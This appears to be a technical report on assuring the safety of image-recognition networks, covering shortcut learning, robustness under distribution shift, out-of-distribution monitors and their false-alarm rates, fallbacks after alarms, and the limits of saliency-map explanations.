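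Suppose half the lesions in an archive are cancerous, and ink marks appear beside 90% of the cancerous lesions and 10% of the harmless ones. A network that classifies by ink alone is right 90% of the time. If the lesion's appearance alone would allow 85% accuracy, training for accuracy will favour the ink. The network will also score 90% on the usual test, because the test images come from the same archive. In a clinic where nobody has marked the lesions yet, it will miss every cancer.

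Retraining with another seed probably wouldn't help with the ink, because using it improves accuracy on the archive, so training rewards every version for doing so. For the stop signs, an equally accurate network without the fault exists, and the maker only has to find it. Removing the ink shortcut, for instance by cropping out the markings before training, means accepting a lower score on the usual test. In both cases, somebody has to suspect the shortcut before they can design a test for it.

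### Predicting accuracy in new conditions

A maker will usually have far more test data from familiar conditions than from new ones, so it would help if accuracy in familiar conditions predicted accuracy in new ones. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues allows almost any relationship between the two when the conditions differ a lot, but Miller and colleagues found that they were much more closely related in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data.

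In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after each accuracy was converted into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. On this scale, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation when the new data were a second collection of photographs like CIFAR-10, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

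Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points, and the centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. New conditions multiply the distance between the centres by *α* and the spread of each cloud by *γ*, and also move the centres in a random direction. If there are many features, a random direction has almost no effect on a given linear classifier, so

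converted accuracy on new data ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × converted accuracy on familiar data.

With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy on familiar data gets about 76% on new data, and one with 98% gets about 92%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

The model assumes that the change is unrelated to what the classifier learned. A spurious correlation violates this assumption, because when the ink disappears, the images lose the very feature that the classifier uses.

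The relationship also failed in several experiments. Networks that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. That result fits their model, which requires the shape of the clouds to stay the same.

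Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this can happen when the training data are noisy and contain nuisance features (features irrelevant to the correct answer). Real datasets often have wrong labels and irrelevant backgrounds, so this could also happen in practice.

The results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50 are consistent with the straight lines. Those copies had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, so their differences under corruption appear as scatter around a single point on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy on familiar data varied widely, and over such a range the trend can be much larger than the scatter.

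The lines are of limited use in a safety case. Finding the line for a new hospital takes labelled images from that hospital, which the maker could use to test the network directly. Without those images, the finding gives the maker a reason to prefer the more accurate of two networks, but the maker can't use it to predict how accurate that network will be at the new hospital.

### Pretraining on very large datasets

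Developers often take a network that someone else has trained on a much larger collection of images and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their corruption tests with Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on the roughly 300 million images in JFT-300M. The table gives the average accuracy of 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, with standard deviations in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

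| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT lost 40% to 47% less accuracy than ResNet-50 under pixelation, blur and changed contrast, but only about 9% less under changed brightness. Some of the improvement may be due to BiT's larger size. BiT still got about half the images wrong under the three worst corruptions. Its 30 copies also differed much more under changed contrast than on ordinary images, even though they had all started from the same pretrained weights.

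Miller and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining depends on the task. On satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate for both familiar and later years, but the same line related the two accuracies with or without pretraining. The pretrained networks were therefore no more robust than their accuracy on familiar years predicted. For wildlife cameras in new places, pretraining changed the relationship between familiar and new accuracy. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which may help with a new camera position on the ground but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

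These measurements are from 2020 and 2021, and developers have since trained much larger models on much more data. The measurements are evidence that broad pretraining can reduce the loss of accuracy, but the maker of a car or a scanner can't use them to determine how much accuracy a current model would lose. In 2025 the National Academies still reported that medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often make more errors at hospitals with a different mix of patients.

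Pretraining also makes it harder to say which inputs are OOD. Miller and colleagues still called the fine-tuning data "in-distribution", but acknowledged that the extra data changed the meaning of the term. If the pretraining data included thousands of foggy streets, a test in fog measures how well the network handles a familiar condition, even if the maker's own images all show clear weather. The maker can't check for this without access to the pretraining data. The test images may also have been in that data, so a good result could partly reflect memorization. Photographs taken after pretraining ended can't have been in the data, but they may still closely resemble images that were.

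A maker can avoid part of the difficulty by testing the network in each condition in the ODD and reporting its accuracy, whether or not the condition is OOD. Not knowing whether a condition is OOD matters more when the maker assumes that it is and wants to use success there as evidence about other conditions. If a network handles fog because its training data included fog, there is little reason to expect that it will handle smoke.

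### Conditions that nobody chose to test

All of these experiments use conditions that somebody selected. If engineers could draw conditions at random, statistical bounds would apply to new ones. Suppose a maker picks 20 hospitals at random from all those that will use its scanner, and the network meets its accuracy target at every one. By the same calculation as for individual signs, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the network would miss the target at fewer than about 14% of the hospitals. With a single hospital, the bound rises to 95%, which makes the claim almost useless. The tumour dataset in WILDS has only one test hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against fitting their methods too closely to it.

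A maker can sample from a list of hospitals, but there is no list of everything that may appear on a road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and which is missing from many datasets. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

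How dangerous a misclassification is depends on what the car does next. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a new sign for another sign that also requires stopping creates no hazard. A car that mistakes a scooter rider for a pedestrian might also act safely if it gives way to all pedestrians, but if it predicts that pedestrians will move at walking speed, it might pull out in front of the rider. Tests in fog, at night and in new cities could all have gone well without revealing this danger, because none of the test images contained a scooter.

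## Experiments on monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor might flag an electric scooter as unlike the training images and reject the detector's output, even if nobody has tested the detector on scooters. In experiments, monitors usually flag images that look very different from the training data, but they miss many new objects that resemble familiar ones. They also reject many images that the network would have handled correctly.

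### Scores and thresholds

Most monitors compute a number for each input, with higher numbers meaning more familiar, and reject the input if the number is below a threshold. The simplest such number is the network's own softmax confidence in its top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP = *e*^(highest score) / sum of *e*^(score) over all classes.

MSP depends only on the differences between the scores. With scores of 10, 8 and 5 for three classes, it is 0.88. With scores of 3, 1 and −2 it is also 0.88, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. The energy score keeps this information:

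energy score = ln(sum of *e*^(score) over all classes).

The score is 10.1 for the first image and 3.1 for the second, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 would accept the first and reject the second.

Other monitors use the network's features, the list of numbers by which its second-to-last layer represents an image. Engineers calculate the average features *μ_c* of the training images in each class *c*, and a covariance matrix *Σ* that describes how features vary around those averages. For an image with features *f*, the Mahalanobis score is

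−min over *c* of (*f* − *μ_c*) *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ_c*)ᵀ.

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 5 units from the nearest class average in the first feature scores −25. An image 5 units away in the second scores only −0.25, because familiar images often vary that much in that feature. A simpler variant, *k*-nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training image. Hybrid methods such as ViM combine features with class scores.

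Engineers set the threshold using familiar images they have held back. If they score 1,000 of these images and place the threshold just above the 50th lowest score, the monitor accepts 950 of them and should accept about 95% of future images from the same distribution. As with conformal prediction, this limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs.

### Results for near and far OOD images

Researchers usually report AUROC, another name for the AUC in the learnability theorems. A monitor that scores images at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The other common measure is FPR95, which *AOE* (2026) defines as the share of OOD images that a monitor accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar images, so a "false positive" is a missed alarm. Other researchers report the share of familiar images that a monitor rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images, so readers have to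 check which definition a paper uses.

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD. *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the familiar data only in containing new classes, and far-OOD if it also has an obviously different style or domain. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), evaluated nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives recent AUROC figures for the same datasets, in per cent:

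| Monitor | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.9 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Energy | 77.0 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 93.4 |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 75.1 | 87.7 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 94.4 |
| ViM | 76.5 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 89.4 | 96.1 |

The newer methods are clearly better than MSP on most of the datasets, but on SSB-hard none of these three is more than 0.2 points better.

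The ranking of monitors also changes with the network. For ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC on far-OOD images of 74.3% for the Mahalanobis score, 85.2% for MSP and 89.5% for energy. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), refined versions of the Mahalanobis score were the best choice for six of the eight classifiers tested. A maker therefore can't choose a monitor from results for someone else's network.

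Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different collection than the familiar ones, so a monitor may detect the difference in photographic style instead of the new object. To avoid this, Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's own validation set for wrongly labelled images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They found 655, covering 522 kinds of object. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray.

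The researchers tested 21 monitors on each of the eight classifiers, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The best combination of monitor and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images, and the best monitor for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. They also tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. Some monitors for these models add a list of names for unfamiliar things and reject an image if it matches those names too well. Across all the tests, every combination accepted at least 51% of the OOD images.

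These images are harder than a random sample of new objects because each had already misled human annotators. They are still relevant to safety, since a new object that people confuse with a familiar one could easily appear on a road. The project also showed that it is hard to decide what counts as OOD. Earlier annotators had marked 474 images as containing no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them.

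### How many alarms are real

A high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs and rejects 5% of familiar ones. A million inputs would produce these alarms:

| | OOD | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 950 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. A camera that takes ten images a second would set off a false alarm every two seconds on average, although the alarms would come in bursts because successive images are similar. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to reject only about 0.1% of familiar inputs while catching 95% of OOD ones.

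Real monitors can do much worse. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best classifier and monitor tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues would catch 35.6% of OOD inputs like those in their test, so only 0.7% of the monitor's alarms would be real. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares OOD and familiar inputs in pairs, regardless of how rare OOD inputs are in use.

If the car moves to a country where one input in ten is OOD, 68% of the first monitor's alarms are real, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A maker therefore needs to know how common OOD inputs are to work out how likely an alarm is to be real, but this is often unknown in an open environment.

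### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some errors. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. It errs on 30 of the OOD images and on 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that rejects exactly the 100 OOD images prevents 30 errors but misses the other 45, and it also rejects 70 images that the network handled correctly.

According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued in 2023 that being out-of-distribution (OOD) is at best a rough proxy for being outside a network's model scope, which they defined as the set of inputs on which the network is acceptably accurate. A network may generalise to new inputs and fail on familiar ones.

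Safety engineers therefore need measures based on the network's errors. The residual hazard is the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, which is 4.5% in the example. The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, here 3%. The availability cost is the share that the network gets right but the monitor rejects, here 7%.

### Why learned features miss new objects

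Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score can't solve the problem of detecting novelty. Confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which familiar class to choose, and feature distances measure whether the features are unusual. But an image from a new class can produce a confident answer and ordinary features.

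In one experiment, a network trained to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so nothing in it favoured features that separate them.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, have a similar problem, according to the National Academies. They learn features that capture how the training images vary, so the features won't reveal a new kind of object that differs from familiar ones only in a way that never varied in those images. Developers try to avoid this by training on the most diverse images they can, but they can't guarantee that the images vary in every way that will matter.

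Li and colleagues tested how much a large, diverse training set helps. They trained a linear classifier on several networks' features for both familiar and OOD images, which a maker can't do for objects that nobody has seen yet. Even with the features of DINOv2, a very large self-supervised network, the classifier's AUROC on a near-OOD dataset was more than 5 points short of perfect. A nonlinear monitor might detect differences that a linear classifier misses, so calling this shortfall irreducible, as Li and colleagues do, seems too strong. But the best practical monitor they tried did worse than the linear classifier.

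Much of this remaining gap arose because a distance score includes features that don't help distinguish familiar images from OOD ones. On four smaller networks, keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed OOD images to choose the combinations, and a choice that improved detection on one OOD dataset worsened it on others.

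Confidence scores failed in other ways. Networks often gave low scores to familiar images that contained several objects, and the scores separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Photographs of striped textures, which belonged to no familiar class, received scores as high as those of familiar images. Across 14 networks, monitors based on class scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

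Li and colleagues also examined common fixes, including outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of extra images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A car using this method might therefore be better at flagging unfamiliar objects but worse at recognizing familiar ones in fog.

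Another fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The National Academies describe a paradox in collecting examples for the extra class. If engineers can collect images of a new object, they will usually want to train the network to recognise it, and then it is no longer new.

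A third fix is to train several networks and reject inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that the networks tend to agree more as the amount of familiar training data grows, even though OOD inputs do not become less likely.

Some bad results may come from faulty benchmarks. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that a monitor for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The benchmark had labelled memos as OOD even though the training data included memos, so treating them as familiar was correct. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. But he found no such overlap in 24 standard pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, so this fault probably doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a classifier with access to OOD examples detected them better than any monitor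 without it, which supports their argument.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) partly defends current methods, using results from 56 networks and 21 monitors. Confidence-based monitors did much worse when the familiar images were ones the network had misclassified. But the study found that monitors could still distinguish OOD images from the hardest familiar ones, so they could do more than recognise likely mistakes.

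Confusing difficult images with new ones may matter less for safety than Li and colleagues suggest. They count it as a failure when a monitor rejects an ambiguous familiar image, but the network is more likely to be wrong about these images, so rejecting them may prevent an accident. Their other finding is more serious, because if a network is confident about a striped texture or computes cat-like features for a dog, a monitor that relies on the same network will accept an image that the network has certainly misclassified.

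### Checking the operational design domain

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring the operating conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive limits on these conditions for a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the conditions that could contribute to it. They then express each condition in measurable units, such as rain in centimetres per hour or visibility in metres. A monitor can compare sensor readings with the limits, and engineers can verify these simple rules by ordinary methods.

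But the readings may come from a neural network. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system that should work only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but the car may rely on computer vision to detect fog or rain. If the vision component makes errors, the car may keep driving in conditions it was not designed for.

The danger is greatest when a monitor and the component it checks fail on the same images. Suppose a sign detector misses the sign in 10% of foggy images, and a fog detector fails to report fog in 10% of foggy images. If the failures are independent, both occur in 1% of the images. If a dirty lens causes both, they can occur together in 10%, and the fog detector flags none of the images with missed signs. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence of how often both fail together, since separate error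 rates can't distinguish these cases.

The National Academies recommend training a domain detector on examples of every way the system could leave its domain. They consider this detector easier to evaluate than a novelty detector because engineers can deliberately collect images in heavy fog or on the wrong kind of road. The results still depend on how well those images represent future departures from the domain, so the Academies suggest that independent teams specify and collect the test data.

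### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They distinguish the types by what the monitor examines:

| Monitor | What it examines | When it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and sideways angles to it, and its roll, pitch and yaw | Any of the six values is outside a fixed range |
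| OOD | The brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image | Any of the four is extreme compared with the training images |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Values inside the network, just before its output | The values are outside the ranges seen when the network was right |

By this definition, the confidence and feature scores described above also count as OMS monitors, because they depend on how the network processed the image.

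Dario and colleagues took their data from LARD, a collection of landing images, and used only its synthetic images, which came from Google Earth Studio. They discarded the training images outside the ODD, which left 7,868 of 12,212. They trained the detector, a small version of YOLOv5, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 further runways, and some of these images were outside the ODD.

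They counted the network as wrong about an image if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. For a correct answer, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together. Many applications require only 50%. The results, as percentages of all test images, were:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
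| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Without a monitor, the network erred on 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors, undetected errors remained on 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected 31.1% of the images, which the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because combining them yields nearly the sum of their separate gains. They also say this loss of availability is too great for a safety-critical system.

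The monitors reduced undetected errors only slightly more than random rejection would have. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and left undetected errors on 10.5%, whereas rejecting the same share at random would have left them on about 12%. The network was wrong on about 18% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% of all images. About 38% of the OMS monitor's alarms were for images the network got wrong, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. Random alarms would have been right 20% of the time.

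This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. Nobody promised that the network would work outside the ODD, so rejecting an image from outside it is correct under the rules even if the network would have found the runway. The OOD monitor was also deliberately simple. The study is therefore better evidence that an input can be unfamiliar without causing an error, or cause an error without being unfamiliar, than evidence of how well the best available monitors perform.

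### Noise and frosted blur

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five of the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had used for ImageNet, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. Some of the results for the other two monitors, again as percentages of all images, were:

| Corruption | Network errors | Undetected by OOD monitor | Correct but rejected by OOD monitor | Undetected by OMS monitor |
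|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 |
| Light defocus blur | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 |

The OOD monitor caught every error the network made on noisy images, at every severity, but only by rejecting nearly all the images. With light noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network handled more than two-thirds of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such noise is rare in practice.

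Medium frosted blur had the opposite result. The network made errors on 38.6% of the images, and errors on 32.7% of the images went undetected. The OOD monitor rejected about 19% of both blurred and ordinary images. The blur apparently misled the network while leaving brightness, saturation, entropy and edges mostly within their usual ranges. Adding the OMS monitor reduced undetected errors only to 27.5% of the images.

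The OMS monitor was the most selective on ordinary images, but it missed most errors on corrupted ones. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, since corruption that disturbs the network can also disturb the values the monitor examines. Another possible reason is that the monitor checks the boxes the network predicts, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses a runway entirely.

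A maker could have reported perfect detection after testing the OOD monitor only on noise, but would have found it almost useless if the only test had been medium frosted blur. These results are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar object, such as a vehicle on the runway, because every corruption in the study changed the whole image.

### What must follow an alarm

An alarm prevents an accident only if the system then does something safer than acting on the rejected output. Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide in advance how to respond to each alert, including what to do immediately, how to assess its effect, and how to correct the underlying problem. The immediate response is often called a fallback.

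A fallback can be mild. The National Academies describe a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, so the system may recognise the object, and at night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is new and might move, the car should stay well away from it. With these responses, false alarms are less disruptive than if the car stopped every time.

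If the car does have to stop, the alarm must come early enough. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), takes one second to react to an alarm and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 105 metres to stop: 30 before it starts to brake and 75 while braking. If the monitor can recognise an object as unfamiliar only within 60 metres, the car must drive no faster than about 77 km/h. Tests that score single images do not measure how early an alarm comes, so a maker has to establish this separately.

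An aircraft can't stop and wait when the monitor raises an alarm. The study's ODD begins 3 nautical miles from the runway and ends at 0.08. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft would reach the runway about 79 seconds after an alarm at the start of that range and about two seconds after one at the end. The pilot or autopilot could abandon the landing and climb, but if the monitor had rejected the runway's appearance, a second approach would probably trigger another alarm. The aircraft therefore needs some way to land without the network.

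The fallback must also work under the conditions that caused the alarm. If fog makes the camera unreliable, a car that uses the same camera to find the hard shoulder may be no safer than one that keeps driving. Radar or a stored map might help if fog doesn't affect them too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking car has an emergency brake, but it acts only when the object detector reports an obstacle, so it doesn't protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

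A fallback has its own risks, and frequent false alarms increase them. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision. In the base-rate example, the car would stop about 54 times for every OOD input the monitor caught. Even if ignoring a real alarm always led to an accident, stopping would reduce accidents only if fewer than one stop in 54 caused one. Handing the input to a person is safer in some settings, such as a hospital where a doctor can look at the scan, but someone who sees dozens of false alarms for each real one may stop checking them carefully.

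In the longer term, the National Academies want operators to collect data on the new objects that monitors detect and to retrain the network to handle them. Retraining will miss new objects that the monitor accepted as familiar, unless somebody finds them another way, such as by investigating an accident.

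## Explanations of network outputs as safety evidence

When a monitor rejects an image, or an accident shows that a network missed something, engineers still don't know what in the image caused the problem. They can look for the cause with a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained network's output produced by a separate method. It is often a picture in which the most influential pixels are bright. Such explanations have helped developers find faults, but they are much weaker evidence that a network has none.

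### Who needs an explanation

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) lists four groups who may need explanations: designers, regulators, pilots and accident investigators. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company whose camera system detects other aircraft.

Designers can use an unreliable explanation method to find faults before release, because they can test any suspicion it raises. For example, Daedalean's network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, and its training images had included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part. Designers who suspect that the network confuses the two shapes can check by showing it more cones.

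A regulator needs a reason to believe the network will work on images nobody has tried, so an explanation of one output is not enough. Cima and colleagues argue that a good record of how developers chose the data, trained the network and bounded its errors is itself an explanation of the whole system. They consider it stronger than any explanation available for complex human decisions. But such a record explains why errors should be rare, not how the network arrives at an answer. It also depends on the developers having identified the operating conditions correctly, which is the same as the OOD premise.

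Because a pilot has only seconds to assess a detection, the most useful explanation may be an enlarged picture of the detected aircraft, which the pilot can check without understanding neural networks. The detector cannot provide such a picture of an aircraft it missed, and a miss may be the more dangerous error because it can end in a collision.

An investigator has more time and wants to know whether an error will happen again, for example whether the network confuses all cones with helicopters or only the one it misclassified. Finding out requires the recorded images and the exact weights in use at the time.

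### How to make a gradient saliency map

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive one of the network's scores, such as the one for "helicopter", is to a small change in each pixel. The method runs the image through the network, then works backwards from that score through the layers to calculate these sensitivities.

Take a network with two pixels, *a* and *b*:

*h* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*), score = 3*h*.

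If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, then *h* is 1.5 and the score is 4.5. The score changes by 3 for each unit of *h*, and *h* changes by 2 for each unit of *a* and by −1 for each unit of *b*. Multiplying these rates along each path gives gradients of 6 for *a* and −3 for *b*. Many maps show only a gradient's magnitude, so *a* would appear twice as bright as *b*.

If *b* is 3 instead, 2*a* − *b* is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. Both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though lowering *b* to 1 would raise the score from 0 to 3. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it may do little to help an investigator find out what would have made the network detect a missed aircraft.

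Researchers have proposed many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels and produces a coarser heatmap. Occlusion, which uses no gradients, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

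### How to make a Shapley attribution

A Shapley attribution, an idea from game theory, starts from a baseline, such as the average output over the training data. It divides the difference between the actual output and the baseline among the input's features. Suppose a sign detector gives these confidences for "stop sign":

| Features present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Red colour only | 30% |
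| Eight-sided shape only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

If the colour comes first, it adds 20 points and the shape then adds 60. If the shape comes first, it adds 30 points and the colour then adds 50. The Shapley attribution is the average over both orders, which is 35 points for the colour and 45 for the shape. These add up to the full difference of 80 points.

For *p* features, the attribution to feature *j* is

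*φ_j* = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so the usual software, SHAP, approximates the result for images by blocking out groups of pixels.

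If a sign's colour faded but its shape remained, confidence would fall from 90% to 40%, a loss of 50 points. The attribution to colour is only 35 points because it averages this case with one in which the shape is missing too. For an engineer worried about faded signs, the 50-point loss is the relevant figure.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

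Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers gave the network's layers random weights. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same pictures however many layers were randomised. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until their outputs matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

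This is likely because some methods mostly trace edges. A simple edge detector, which uses no network and no training data, produces images much like these maps. An engineer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network has detected the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

Another popular method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input image. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in the network's top layers, the positive and negative signs in the method's maps almost immediately stopped being related to the original signs. But the bird in the input image was still visible in the maps, so someone judging them by eye could miss the change.

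These tests only rule out the worst methods, and a method's result can depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a smoothed form of guided backpropagation failed the random-weights test on Faster R-CNN, one of several detectors it examined. A maker would therefore have to repeat the test on its own network.

Cima and colleagues include both tests in their suggested requirements for saliency maps. They also suggest that a map should be brightest around the object, which seems risky. If a network relies on the sky behind an aircraft, an accurate map will be brightest in the sky. A developer who chooses the method that best highlights aircraft may choose one that hides this fault.

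### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

The most common argument for explanations is that they expose spurious correlations. In one well-known case, a saliency map revealed that a classifier for dogs and wolves relied on snow. But the researchers had built that classifier as a demonstration, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The shortcut, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, appeared only in images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if its prediction switched to the shortcut's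 class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

They then measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. On their scale, 1 means identical, and unrelated images usually score well below 0.1. These are the average scores of plain gradient maps for images with a tag:

| Images | Faulty network, which uses the tag | Normal network, which doesn't |
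|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag in faulty networks, but they highlighted it almost as much in normal ones, and for dogs slightly more in the normal ones. An engineer who saw a bright tag therefore could not conclude that the network was using it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

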